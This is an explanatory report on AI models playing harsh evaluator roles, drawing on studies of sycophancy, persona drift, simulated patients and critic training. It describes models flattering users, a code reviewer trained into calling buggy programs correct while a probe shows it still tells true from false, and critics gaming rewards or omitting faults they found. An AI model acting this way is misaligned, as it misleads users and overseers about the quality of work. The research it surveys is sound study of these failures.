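Counting words can't show how much of the praise was undeserved. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 3) are also old now. A teacher might have good reason to encourage an unmotivated student, but a student's race is no measure of an essay's quality, so the extra praise for Black students can't be a response to merit. In *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females* (del Guidice, 2026), Tan and Phalen say they can only speculate about the cause.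 Human teachers show a similar bias, which models may have learned from teachers' writing. Training meant to remove negative stereotypes may also have introduced positive ones.

Giving a model an evaluator's role doesn't stop what it knows about the person from affecting its feedback. If the founder mentions that she left school at sixteen, or that this is her third attempt, a model playing the boss may go easier on her without saying so. But the study had no condition without the teacher role, so it can't show whether that role increased or reduced praise overall.

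### Whether a harsh role removes the inflation

A strict prompt can lower scores, as Song and colleagues found, but that alone doesn't correct inflation when good and weak work get similar marks. Of the two bioscience essays, the models would give the weak one about 66 and the excellent one about 67. A role that took 16 marks off everything would bring the weak essay down to its proper 50, but it would leave the excellent one at 51. The role has to make the model more critical of the weak essay in particular, which requires the model to read it more closely.

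Models may also be poor at playing unpleasant people. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had leading models of 2025 play 800 fictional characters, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model deducted points for each moment when the portrayal didn't fit the character, according to how serious it was. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

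Most of the fall in scores came between flawed but good characters and egoists, roughly where a ruthless boss belongs. The whole drop from paragon to villain is modest, though. Under the scoring formula, a model would lose about as much if its worst slip were rated one point more serious on a five-point scale. Models did worst with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", which a tough but honest reviewer doesn't need, so a model that plays liars badly might still play an examiner very well.

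How the models failed is more relevant to the founder, because they often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. A model told to be a ruthless boss could similarly turn harsh instead of checking the cost sheet. That would produce the contemptuous reply from the start of this report, or an insult followed by a score of 9. This is a reasonable worry, but Yi and colleagues didn't test it, since they studied fiction rather than feedback.

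*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to its default character, the helpful assistant. According to The Decoder, the researchers placed 275 roles along this direction in three open models. Ghosts, hermits and bards were far from the assistant, while advisors, tutors and evaluators were close to it. A model asked to play an evaluator may therefore stay close to its usual character, and could easily keep its habit of praise. Playing a tyrant might take it further away. But the axis measures resemblance to the assistant, not accuracy, and nothing suggests that more distant roles would review work better.

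The subject of the conversation also moves the model along the axis. Bounded tasks such as editing and technical explanation kept models close to the assistant, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own consciousness drew them away. Going through a cost sheet is a bounded task, so it probably pulls a model playing the boss back toward the ordinary assistant. If the founder confides that she will lose her house if the business fails, the model may drift away, but in the cases that The Decoder describes, drift led models to reinforce delusions, which is little better than flattering the user.

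Assigned roles also weaken over long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight characters, including Michael Scott, the manager from the sitcom *The Office*, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. Although the instruction to play the character stayed in place throughout, the models gradually lost the character's style and knowledge, and their answers became more like those of the same model with no role. The loss was greater when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character about itself.

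Few people talk to a chatbot for 100 rounds, but the decline began earlier than that. Suppose the founder spends an afternoon revising her plan with the boss, and his score rises from 5 to 8. Some of the rise may come from her better cost sheet, and some may come from the assistant returning to its usual generosity as it drifts out of the role. She can't tell how much comes from each during the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't measure scores or praise, so nobody knows how large this effect would be. Pasting the first draft and the latest one into separate new chats would give her a fairer comparison.

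In Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, a model played an actual boss, though its job was to manage money rather than mark essays. An AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop and gave too many discounts and free items, so Anthropic added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve spending. Cash sounded like a boss, insisting in one message to Claudius on profit margins of at least 50% and ending with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire."

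Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers. But according to *Project Vend 2*, a summary of the experiment, Cash approved eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it refused, which suggests more than 800 approvals. The role seems to have worked best on the problem Anthropic introduced it to fix, while the leniency continued elsewhere. The experiment had no second shop without a chief executive for comparison, and some customers may have deserved their refunds. Still, Cash combined a harsh manner with generous decisions, and a user who saw only the messages would have thought it much stricter than it was.

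Few studies have directly tested the founder's situation. Song and colleagues changed the scoring rules along with the role, and their models weren't addressing the people who produced the work. Tan and colleagues used older models and never removed the teacher role. Vennemeyer and colleagues used more recent models but gave them no role. None of the three studies gave a current model the same person's work with and without a harsh persona and measured the excess praise each time.

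Based on indirect evidence, a harsh role will probably remove compliments more reliably than it corrects inflated judgments, because a model can drop compliments without reassessing the work. The role is likely to affect the verdict more when the prompt includes explicit scoring rules, and less as the conversation goes on.

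## When to stay in character and when to step out

A harsh role doesn't reliably make a model's judgment more accurate, so a founder who asks a model to play a ruthless boss still needs a way to get the model's own assessment of her plan. The model could give it in character, out of character, or not at all.

### Four ways to answer the founder

Her lunch delivery plan deserves about a 6. It has solid interviews and a cost sheet with no courier in it. Four designs would answer her request differently:

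- Full immersion, where the character decides everything, including the score: "Lunch? I skip lunch. So does everyone who matters. 3 out of 10. Why are you still in my office?"
- Refusal, where the model declines the role: "I'd rather not play a ruthless boss, but I can review the plan. It's about a 6. The demand looks real, but you left out the courier, so you'd make $3 a lunch instead of $7."
- The honest boss, where the role supplies the manner and the model supplies the verdict: "Who carries the lunches, pigeons? Pay a courier and your $7 is $3. Good interviews. It's a 6, and it stays a 6 until you fix the costs."
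- The debrief, where the model plays the boss in full and then steps out of character: "3 out of 10. Get out." Then: "Speaking as myself, I'd give it a 6. The boss ignored your interviews, which are good evidence. But you do need to add $4 a lunch for a courier."

### The case for full immersion

The founder may have a good reason for choosing this boss. If she is about to meet a lender who sneers at everyone, she needs to practice keeping her temper while someone sneers at her, and a boss who keeps pausing to reassure her won't give her that practice.

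Medical schools apply the same principle when they hire simulated patients, people who learn to portray a patient's symptoms and behaviour, so that students can make their first mistakes with someone who isn't ill. *Medical students' experiences of working with simulated patients in challenging communication training* (Isaksson, Krabbe and Ramklint, 2022) is based on interviews with 23 students who had practised difficult consultations with actors. An actor who kept breaking off to say that the student was doing fine would spoil the exercise.

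But everyone knows when a simulated consultation ends. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) sets out professional standards for this work, under which organizers should leave time afterwards for performers to come out of the role or talk the session over. Medical training is therefore a good argument for immersion during a rehearsal, but not for continuing the role-play when the founder wants to know how good her plan is.

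Feedback can make people perform worse, which is a problem for anyone who defends full immersion by saying that harshness makes people work harder. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 results, covering 23,663 observations, on what happens when people receive information about how well they are doing. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of people without it. But feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the results.

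Kluger and DeNisi found no average difference in effect between telling people they had failed and telling them they had succeeded. So there is no general reason to expect a score of 3 to motivate or discourage the founder more than a 9 would.

They theorize that feedback works less well as it moves people's attention from the task to themselves. "You forgot to pay the courier" keeps the founder's mind on her cost sheet, while "Did you write this on the bus?" gets her thinking about what the boss thinks of her. But the theory concerns ordinary feedback, and an insult she requested may hurt less.

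The model can stay fully in character during a roast or in the middle of a rehearsal. Staying in character becomes a problem when the user still relies on the character's verdict after the role-play ends.

### What false verdicts do to people

User choice is a weaker argument when the verdict is false, because people tend to like the verdicts that mislead them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal disputes, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed what some participants had done and disapproved of what others had done.

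Participants who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the situation. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. If a developer let users vote on the four designs, they might well choose the boss who gives out 9s.

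A second experiment is more useful for evaluator personas because it varied the style of a reply separately from its content. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would have said they were wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised their sense of being right by about 62%, while style had no detectable effect on it.

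Cheng and colleagues didn't test a gruff style, so their evidence about the boss is indirect, but it suggests that a gruff tone won't protect the founder from an inflated 9. The tone could even make the 9 more harmful. In the remaining experiment, endorsement had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective, and a ruthless boss probably seems more objective than a cheerful assistant.

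The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than endorsement making them surer. That would also be a problem for full immersion, because the founder could abandon a decent plan because of an undeserved 3.

She might show the 3 to someone more experienced, but an expert won't necessarily correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Some saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, while others saw one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given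 the 5, and the rest read that an AI had.

| The 5 was | Average error after review, "colleague" | Average error after review, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers left more of the error in a harsh mark uncorrected when they thought the mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, while the unadjusted averages give about 14%. When the mark was lenient, thinking it came from an AI made no significant difference.

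The table also shows that the review was weak under either label. A teacher who changed nothing would be 3 points out, so roughly half of the harsh error remained, and more than half of the lenient one. These teachers had a list of the right answers, but a friend who looks over the founder's plan has to notice the missing courier without one. The lack of a list might also make the friend read more carefully, though.

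Goulas and colleagues suggest, on mixed evidence, that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, which would fit the ruthless boss. The teachers still rated the AI's ability below the colleague's when the mark was harsh, but the gap was smaller.

### Why refusing the role doesn't settle it

Refusing to play the boss looks safe. The model gives the founder its real score, a 6, instead of a fictional one. Its answer also loses little expertise, since Zheng and colleagues found that assigned roles don't reliably improve a model's answers.

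She gives up the bluntness, which she had a right to ask for. Many people find ordinary feedback so padded that they can't tell what is wrong with their work. If the model refuses, she may take the plan to another product that will play along and give her a 9.

Dropping the role doesn't guarantee candour either. All four models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested sometimes over-praised people even though the models weren't playing a role. *Experiences of simulated patients in providing feedback in communication skills teaching* (George, Wells and Cushing, 2022) reports a similar problem among human performers, based on six focus groups with 30 experienced simulated patients in London.

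Most of these performers preferred to give feedback out of role. They described in-role feedback as "raw unfiltered emotions and reactions", and thought they could be more constructive as themselves. But out of role they also felt pressure to be positive, often from the tutor running the session, and many said this kept them from being fully honest. One recalled a tutor who wanted every comment to start with "it was great", even though the consultation had not been great.

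A model that stops playing the boss returns to its role as an assistant, which has its own pressures. The founder could get compliments instead of insults and still not hear about the courier.

A model should decline a role that would defeat the purpose of the request. If someone asks it to play a boss who approves everything, and also to check whether the wiring in her new kitchen is safe, it can't do both, so it should tell her that and check the wiring.

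### The honest boss and the devil's advocate

If the model plays the boss honestly, the founder gets the tone she asked for and a score she can use. She doesn't have to reconcile it with a second score, and if she sends a screenshot to her business partner, the partner also sees a 6.

This design has a weakness, which is that she may not believe him. When a boss in a game complains about her costs, she can assume he is only playing his part. Research on devil's advocates, people asked to argue against a group, suggests this is a serious worry.

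*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of a devil's advocate with a dissenter who really held the opposing view. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes a related experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people also preferred a low figure. In the dissent conditions, another person, B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, and others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written B's arguments in advance and used the same ones either way, so any difference between the two groups could not be due to sincere dissenters arguing better.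 The participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original thoughts from repetitions of what others had said.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains the difference by saying that someone who truly disagrees with you stimulates your thinking, but you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. The founder has this problem with her boss. If she says, "But the interviews prove people want this," and he roars back, she can't tell whether she has lost the argument or he is just staying in character.

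B didn't mean it in either condition; only the participants' beliefs about B differed. A dishonest product could therefore get the benefit of sincerity by having the boss swear he means a score that was invented for the role. An honest one can tell the founder before the review, "The rudeness is an act, but the score is what I actually think." That removes her excuse for ignoring the courier, though it's unclear whether one sentence is enough to make her treat the boss as a real critic.

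Even acknowledged role-play can be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectic inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions, though they took longer. The study didn't include a sincere dissenter, so its result is compatible with Nemeth's, and a role-played critic may be worth having even if a real one is better.

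The honest boss is also too fair for some kinds of practice. If the founder's real lender is likely to dismiss good evidence, she needs to rehearse with someone who does the same. If the boss stops to admit that her interviews are solid, she doesn't practice the hardest part.

### Playing the role, then stepping out

The debrief works better in that case because the boss can be as unreasonable as any lender, and the founder still gets an honest assessment afterwards. Simulated patients routinely do something similar, and their experience shows what can go wrong.

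Lovink, Geelkerken and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulation to Conversation*, analysed 20 recorded feedback sessions at a Dutch university, each with a different simulated patient and no teacher in the room. They split the recordings into 120 one-minute episodes and classed 36 as meaningful because the students in them took up and discussed one another's points.

The performers had instructions to give feedback only from the patient's position, but they also gave advice as if they were experts and sometimes commented on the exercise from outside. One performer, who had played a patient who talks too much, told the student to practise interrupting, then added that it had been lovely to talk so much. A first-year student has to work out that the advice doesn't conflict with the patient's reaction.

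These shifts may have enriched the discussion, as Lovink and colleagues think, but their study can't show it. They examined the performers' behaviour only in the 36 meaningful episodes, so the shifts may have been just as common in the others. They also didn't test whether the students got better at consultations.

A model that switched between boss and assistant without warning would confuse the founder more than the performer confused the student, because the founder has no face or voice to go by. The model should therefore mark the change in words, such as "Speaking as myself". George and colleagues mention a halfway position called "role neutral", in which the performer stays in the role but drops the scene's emotions. A model playing the boss could do this by no longer shouting and going through the cost sheet line by line. That might suit a long review, but it is a poor way to withdraw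 a false score, since the founder would still be hearing from the boss.

Withdrawing the score matters because the first number she hears may stick, even after the debrief gives her a second. The Greek teachers stayed close to a 5 even though the list in front of them showed it was wrong. If the debrief just adds "I'd say 6", she may still think of the plan as a 4 or a 5. It would be better to say that the 3 was part of the act and explain what it left out.

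She may also make the opposite mistake and reject the boss's true criticisms along with the false ones. The London performers said that students who had done badly often blamed the simulation, saying a real patient wouldn't behave like that. The founder could say the same of the boss. So the debrief has to tell her which of his criticisms were true, and it will help her most if it focuses on things she can change, such as the courier and the lack of cash for slow months. The standards for simulated patients likewise call for feedback on behaviour that is observable and modifiable.

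Unlike a medical student, who can't easily walk out before the feedback, the founder can close the window as soon as she reads "3 out of 10" and never see the debrief. If she asked for a review, the model should give its plain assessment in the same message as the boss's verdict. If she asked for a rehearsal, the assessment can wait until the rehearsal ends, and the model can tell her at the start that it is coming.

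Nobody seems to have compared the four designs directly, so choosing between them depends on arguments and on evidence from similar situations. For the bare request "Be my ruthless boss and review this business plan", the honest boss looks like the best default, because it does the least damage if the model has misread what the user wants. The debrief is better for rehearsals, and full immersion suits entertainment.

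### When the boss should step out

Even a model that plays a boss honestly sometimes has to step out of the role. Simulated-patient programmes plan for this. According to Lewis and colleagues, performers and the organizations that hire them should know beforehand on what grounds and how someone can end a simulation that is doing harm. A model has no such briefing with its user, so it needs conditions it can apply during the conversation. Four plausible ones, all of which need some refinement, are a sincere question, distress, high stakes, and a third party who relies on the score.

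#### A sincere question

If the founder is rehearsing for the bank and asks, "Would you lend me the money?", a model that replied in its own voice would ruin the scene. Asking for the loan is the climax of her pitch, and she wants to hear what a hostile lender says. So the obvious rule, to step out and answer that question plainly, doesn't work in this case.

The words are the same either way, but the model can tell the two cases apart by considering what she could do with the answer, much as in the reliance test. While she is practicing her pitch, a made-up lender's "no" gives her something to respond to. If she has stopped pitching and is deciding whether to apply at all, that "no" doesn't help her, and she needs the model's own view.

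When the model can't tell whether the user is rehearsing or asking in earnest, it can add a short aside and then return to the role: "Speaking as myself for a second, I'd fix the costs before you apply. Now, where were we?" The aside interrupts a rehearsal for only a few seconds, and it may save a user who wanted a real answer from a rejected application.

#### Distress

Human performers already treat distress as a reason to stop. *Standardized Patient Simulation Using SBIRT* describes training in which simulated patients learned to call a time-out if a student became flustered or reacted emotionally to the material.

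Some people rehearse because they get flustered. A founder who freezes in front of lenders may want to feel that panic at home first and learn to talk through it. If the model playing the lender turns gentle at the first sign of nerves, she doesn't get that practice. Written messages are also easy to misread, since "I'm dying here" can be a joke.

A time-out handles this better than ending the role-play. The model can pause, ask whether she wants to go on, and resume if she does. If she seems to be in real danger, it should stop playing the boss altogether. Developers have to allow for such pauses when they test a practice system. For example, a grader who applied Conversation Coach's rule about staying in character literally would count a time-out as a failure.

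When a founder is upset, the model can be gentle, but it should not change its verdict and still has to mention the courier. Telling her that her plan is ready would give her the sort of comfort that made Cheng's participants more certain and less willing to put things right.

#### High stakes

High stakes are not in themselves a reason to stop a rehearsal. Suppose the founder mentions that she is going to remortgage her house. Staying in character can seem reckless at that point, but if she is rehearsing for a meeting about the mortgage tomorrow, the stakes make a realistic boss more valuable.

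When the stakes are high, the model should give her a plain assessment before she signs, though it can wait until after the rehearsal. The assessment should also be fuller than usual. A one-line "it's a 6" is enough for a weekend project, but someone about to risk her house should also hear how uncertain the 6 is.

The rule can also miss real stakes, because the founder may not mention the house. People don't usually explain their finances to an invented boss. The model therefore can't treat silence about the stakes as permission to give a false score, which is another reason to prefer a boss character who scores honestly in ordinary reviews.

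#### A third party who relies on the score

A score can also reach people outside the role-play. If the founder forwards the boss's score of 3 to her business partner, he may pull out because of a number the model gave in character.

The model should step out of character when someone relies on a score without knowing what role or standard produced it. In a pitching contest with a "ruthless AI judge", where every entrant has read the marking scale and knows that a 4 is a good score, the judge doesn't need to step out of character, even though the entrants rely on the scores and prizes depend on them.

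Stepping out of character is also harder here, because there may be no conversation to do it in. If a program extracts the score and discards the rest, even a careful debrief is lost. The developer then has to make the output itself honest, either by storing the standard next to the score or by asking for a score with no persona.

A human check at the end helps less than one would hope, since many of the Greek teachers only partly corrected a wrong mark. The University of Cambridge researchers who tested AI marking of student essays suggest a more modest use, as a "second pair of eyes". A person and the AI both mark the essay, and if their marks differ widely, a person looks at it again. The AI's mark never becomes the student's mark, which matters because the systems they tested gave higher marks for length and wide vocabulary.

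Even this arrangement needs an examiner that marks straightforwardly. If a developer told the AI to be ruthless and it took ten marks off every essay, good and bad essays would both show a large gap. The staff would have to reread nearly all of them, or raise the threshold and miss the essays that needed a second look.

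## Training a model to criticise accurately

Honesty is useful in a model playing a boss only if the model's judgment is sound. If it never notices the missing courier, rules about when to step out of character won't help the founder. Developers can train a model to find faults, but the result depends heavily on what the training rewards.

If a developer only rewards a critic (a model trained to find faults) for each real fault it names, the critic can list every complaint anyone has made about a business plan and be rewarded when the list happens to include the real problem with the courier. If the developer only penalizes invented faults, the critic can avoid any penalty by reporting nothing. So the reward has to count both real faults and false alarms. It also has to cover how serious each fault is and how sure the critic is of it, because the founder needs to know that the problem with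 the courier matters more than her choice of font.

### From written critiques to inserted bugs

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to imitate critiques that people had written. Most of the work was on short summaries of one aspect of a text. For example, one summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they could see the model's critiques.

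The critique task required the model to find a flaw even in a perfect summary, as many people imagine a ruthless boss would. Saunders and colleagues therefore separately trained the model to answer yes or no to whether a summary had any flaws, and its answer could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique. A boss would also do well to check whether work has any flaws before criticising it.

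The models were also better at recognizing a flawed answer than at explaining the flaw, and this gap was not clearly smaller in larger models. A model might therefore mark the founder's plan down because of the courier without mentioning the courier.

Rewards can teach a critic to find faults that people miss, which imitation can't easily do, but somebody has to know which faults are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved this for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews computer code, by paying contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then described each bug as if reporting it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.

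The same contractor, who already knew what was wrong with the program, then ranked several critiques of it. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, and used that model to train CriticGPT. A developer could do the same with business plans by deleting the courier cost from a complete cost sheet and rewarding critics that notice the omission.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. The researchers suspect the cause was the raters, who agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check against.

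Inserted bugs, however, were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. A critic trained on examples where a courier had been deleted might become very good at noticing deletions but still miss a founder's ordinary optimism about her sales.

### More faults found, more faults invented

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug. It was also more likely to include a nitpick or a bug that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues couldn't remove this trade-off, but they found a way to adjust it without retraining the critic. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

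reward model's score + m × number of passages criticized,

where m is a number the developer chooses.

Suppose one review of the lunch plan makes two solid points and scores 3.0, while another makes six points, some of them padding, and scores 2.0. Each point then adds m to the review's score. The short review ranks higher when m is 0.1, with 3.2 against 2.6, but the long one ranks higher when m is 0.5, with 5.0 against 4.0. So m determines how much fault-finding the user gets, whatever tone the critic uses.

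McAleese and colleagues say they don't know the best setting. It probably depends on the user. A nitpick wastes a few minutes of the founder's time, and a missed courier could ruin her business, so she should want a fairly long list. But a convincing invented fault could make her drop a decent plan. Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. The founder can do some of this checking herself by looking for the courier in her own cost sheet.

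False alarms remained a problem after CriticGPT. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of automated code review, found that developers received so many invalid warnings that the tools' use was severely limited. Most of these warnings arose because the tools lacked context, such as a project's own conventions. Similarly, a model reviewing a business plan might wrongly object that delivery costs are missing if it doesn't know that the founder's brother has offered to do the deliveries for free.

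### Rewarding a critic when the work improves

Another way to train a critic is to reward it when its advice helps. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model answer maths problems, a second criticise the answers, and the first revise them, while training only the critic.

A critic rewarded for every correct revised answer became too cautious and left many wrong answers alone. Another critic received a reward of 1.0 for getting a wrong answer corrected and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. It became too aggressive, and its advice led the answering model to spoil correct answers. Each reward improved the critic's judgment of one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened its judgment of the other.

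This matters when a model plays a boss because rewarding improvement seems so natural. If the founder's plan is already sound, the best advice is to leave it alone, but a critic rewarded mostly for repairs has little incentive to say so.

Xi and colleagues got better results by training the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. In the second, they also rewarded it when the revised answer was correct. The figures below are for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a set of competition maths problems.

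| Critic | Correct judgments of the original answer | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Two-stage training | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Judgment improved far more than the final answers did, perhaps because a weak solver can't always use good criticism. A critic may also need practice at the work it criticises. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) found that a model trained both to solve maths problems and to critique solutions became a better critic than one trained only to critique. If this carries over to business, a model that has practised writing cost sheets should be better at spotting a missing courier cost.

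An overall accuracy figure can make a critic look better than it is. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning to judge whether AI coding agents had completed their tasks, and 78% of its verdicts were correct. But about two thirds of the attempts had succeeded, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 66%. The trained model caught 64% of the failures, and 31% of the attempts it marked as failures had succeeded.

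### When nobody can check the praise

A developer can confirm a specific fault more easily than the absence of faults. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how this affects a model that reviews computer programs. The model could call a program correct, or call it buggy and supply an input that makes it fail. A test can confirm that the input causes a failure, but no set of tests proves that a program has no bugs. So the model received a reward of b whenever it said "correct", whether or not that was true, and a reward of r whenever it supplied an input that made the program fail.

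On a buggy program, "correct" always earns b. If the model's failing inputs work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honesty would survive if

pr / b > 1.

One of their models started with a p of 0.735, so if b is 1, r has to be more than about 1.36. In a run slightly below the threshold, with the ratio at 0.95, the model ended up calling nearly every buggy program correct.

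Raising r too far makes the model too harsh instead of too lenient. Before reinforcement learning, this model called 80% of correct programs correct, and a second model did so for 74%. Both stayed close to those levels with r at 2. With r at 3, the figures fell to 45% and 52%, so the models rejected about half of the correct programs.

These were single runs on small models, so the exact limits may not hold elsewhere. Practice also raises p during training, which can rescue a run that starts just below the threshold. But the basic problem still applies to the founder, because "You left out the courier" is easy to verify, while verifying "This plan is sound" might take two years of trading.

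Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models on logic puzzles and examined ones that had learned to bluff. A probe they had fitted before the training still separated true claims from false ones with high accuracy, so the models had retained the distinction even though they had stopped reporting it.

### Reviewers of scientific papers

A scientific paper is more like a business plan than code is, because a reviewer has to weigh its argument as well as check it. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to review machine-learning papers. The model reads one section at a time and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and findings. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite an entry in the log.

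The test of ProReviewer used 115 papers, each with one deliberately inserted logical error. ProReviewer mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. The best competing method, which used a model with 397 billion parameters, found 21%, and two reviewers trained only by imitation found 2% and 5%. ProReviewer's training helped a great deal, but the system still missed almost three-quarters of the errors.

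The reward may explain part of this, because it gave no credit for catching errors. It covered valid actions, a complete review, technical depth, references to specific content, and a score close to the human average. A complete review had to include at least one weakness, so the model lost reward if it found nothing wrong with a good paper. ProReviewer sometimes recorded the inserted error in its log but left it out of the review. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues suspected a similar failure to mention known flaws.

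Two people checked 120 of the model's review points against the papers. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the log entries they cited were faithful to the paper. Many of the mistakes came from reading the wrong row or column of a table. A model playing a boss could make the same kind of mistake and give the founder a well-documented complaint about a cost that isn't hers.

### Critics that learn to sound severe

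A critic can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that compare two answers, explain their faults and choose the better one. Guessing gets half of these choices right. Compared with human critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. Training that rewards only the choice also rewards these flawed explanations.

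Wang and colleagues added a reward for raising the same main points as a human critic. They considered measuring only recall, the share of the human's points that the model mentioned, but found that this tends to let a model game the reward, since it can raise its recall by complaining about more things. They instead chose a measure that also falls when the model adds points the human didn't make.

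A critic rewarded only for its choices relied on words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the new critic more often used "unusable" and "incorrect". The new critic's criticism also seems to have been more useful, not just harsher. When another model revised computer code using only the critiques, 87.2% of the results passed their tests with the new critic, compared with 82.3% with the other.

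Other rewards can encourage the same padding. *Sphinx* (2026) trained a code reviewer against a checklist of points that a good review should cover, then had to add a penalty for length because longer reviews cover more of the points. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes REMOR, a system whose reward counts criticism as one sign of a good review, alongside qualities such as relevance. If the reward counted only criticism, it would favour a boss who complains about everything.

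One defence against inaccurate criticism is to repair the alleged fault and see whether the complaint goes away. *CIVER* (2026) does this for code reviews, comparing how a criticism changes after a targeted repair and after an unrelated change. The method could distinguish defective code from the repaired version 77% of the time. Similarly, if the founder adds $4 a lunch for a courier to her cost sheet and the boss still says she forgot delivery, the complaint wasn't based on the sheet.

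### Rewarding honest probabilities

When a critic is unsure whether a plan has a fault, it has to say how likely the fault is. Suppose the evidence gives the lunch plan a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, perhaps that office managers like the idea but won't pay for it. A boss might say 5% to flatter the founder or 90% to show off. Training can discourage both errors with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

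A common example is the Brier score. Let q be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if the flaw turns out to be real and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

(q − a)².

With a true chance of 30%, the average penalty is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)².

The 0.21 is unavoidable, since nobody knows how the plan will turn out. The rest comes from misreporting. The table compares the Brier score with a penalty that looks just as reasonable, the absolute difference between q and a.

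| The boss says | Average Brier penalty | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (flattering) | 0.2725 | 0.32 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% (theatrical) | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The honest boss gets the lowest penalty under the Brier score. If the penalty is the plain distance instead, the flatterer does better than the honest boss, and saying 0% would do better still. A developer who used plain distance would be training the model to report every risk under 50% as 0%.

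In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a model that answers questions and states its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. They proved that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

The proof doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. Another well-known one, the logarithmic score, has no upper limit on its penalty. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 on average for correctness and lose about 0.69 for uncertainty. An obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score higher, because it would earn nothing and lose nothing. A model trained that way to play a boss might make absurd criticisms and state 0% confidence in them.

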